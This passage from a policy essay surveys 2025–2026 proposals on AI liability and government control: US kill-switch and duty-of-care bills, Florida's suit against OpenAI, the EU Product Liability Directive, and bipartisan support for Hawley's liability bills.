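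Some members of Congress want to give officials more direct control. In July, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). In September, Reuters reported that the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models and give developers a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks. A negligence claim requires such a duty, but the final text would have to specify whether victims could sue over a breach.

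Lawsuits can also lead to a form of licensing. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Dickinson Wright reports that the attorney general wants a court to bar the company from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved. If the court agreed, it would impose something like a license on one company without a vote by a legislature.

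### Europe's two directives

The European Union has gone further with strict liability than any American legislature, though it built on an existing law. Since 1985, European manufacturers have been liable for injuries from defective products even when they were careful. The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes clear that software, including AI systems, counts as a product. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

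The directive makes these claims easier to win. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume that a system is defective if the victim shows that a defect is likely but would have excessive difficulty proving it because the system is so complex. A developer can be liable for faults that appear after the sale, for instance through a software update. The directive also stops member states from capping a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical products.

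But the developer is still liable only if the product was defective, and it usually has a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer could use that defense after the kind of unforeseen failure that worries Weil, although member states may rule it out. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use exclusively for work. A company in Hugging Face's position would therefore get nothing. The directive also doesn't require insurance or provide for punitive damages.

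The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims with negligence claims. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a company had been careless, the court could in some cases have presumed that this carelessness led to the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

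Europe's experience suggests that liability is not always the easier choice. It passed the AI Act, a large body of safety rules, in 2024, but gave up on a fairly modest change to negligence law for AI. It extended strict liability to AI only by updating the rules for all products. Neither the abandoned proposal nor the product update included the additional damages that Hanson and Weil want for near misses.

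### Who supports liability

Support for liability crosses party lines, but among Republicans it depends heavily on Hawley. According to RiverBender's *Durbin, Hawley, Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, the AI LEAD Act's endorsers include the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers; several children's online safety groups; and Encode AI, which campaigns on AI safety. Durbin had previewed the bill at a hearing where three parents testified that chatbots had harmed their children. This coalition formed around harm to chatbot users and might be less interested in paying for the theory and expert witnesses needed to support Weil's punitive damages.

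Hawley doesn't seem to regard liability as an alternative to licensing. The same week he introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025, he and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to get federal approval before deploying advanced systems. At a hearing in September 2026, he said he didn't know whether AI was an existential threat, but that its makers should pay for the damage it did. He also rejected giving AI companies an antitrust exemption, though Weil thinks one may be justified.

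At that hearing, the Republican senators Joni Ernst and Rick Scott stressed competition with China, and MeriTalk notes that President Trump has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Blumenthal dismissed the safety pledge AI companies had just signed at the White House, on the grounds that the companies could simply stop being "morally bound".

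Weil's comparison with a ban holds up fairly well. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. They announced it without a Republican partner, whereas each of Hawley's liability bills had sponsors from both parties from the start.

Liability is easier to pass than a ban, but this proves little because a ban is the hardest alternative to pass. Senate Majority Leader Thune, Cruz and Obernolte have shown interest in a government power to stop a particular model in an emergency, and Anthropic has itself offered a limited version. None of these Republicans has endorsed strict liability for AI. After the attack on Hugging Face, this narrow form of government control may therefore have become easier to pass than the liability Weil wants. It may also be more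 useful against dangers that officials notice in time, though liability would still matter for those they miss.

Insurance has the least political support of the three parts of Weil's proposal that matter most for large accidents. The panel that Keith reported on in October discussed compulsory insurance modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, but it was a meeting of experts on Capitol Hill, not a committee considering a bill.

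The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, says they plan to require independent tests of advanced systems and may also clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm. Trump can veto whatever they pass, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, so they would need many Republicans besides Hawley.
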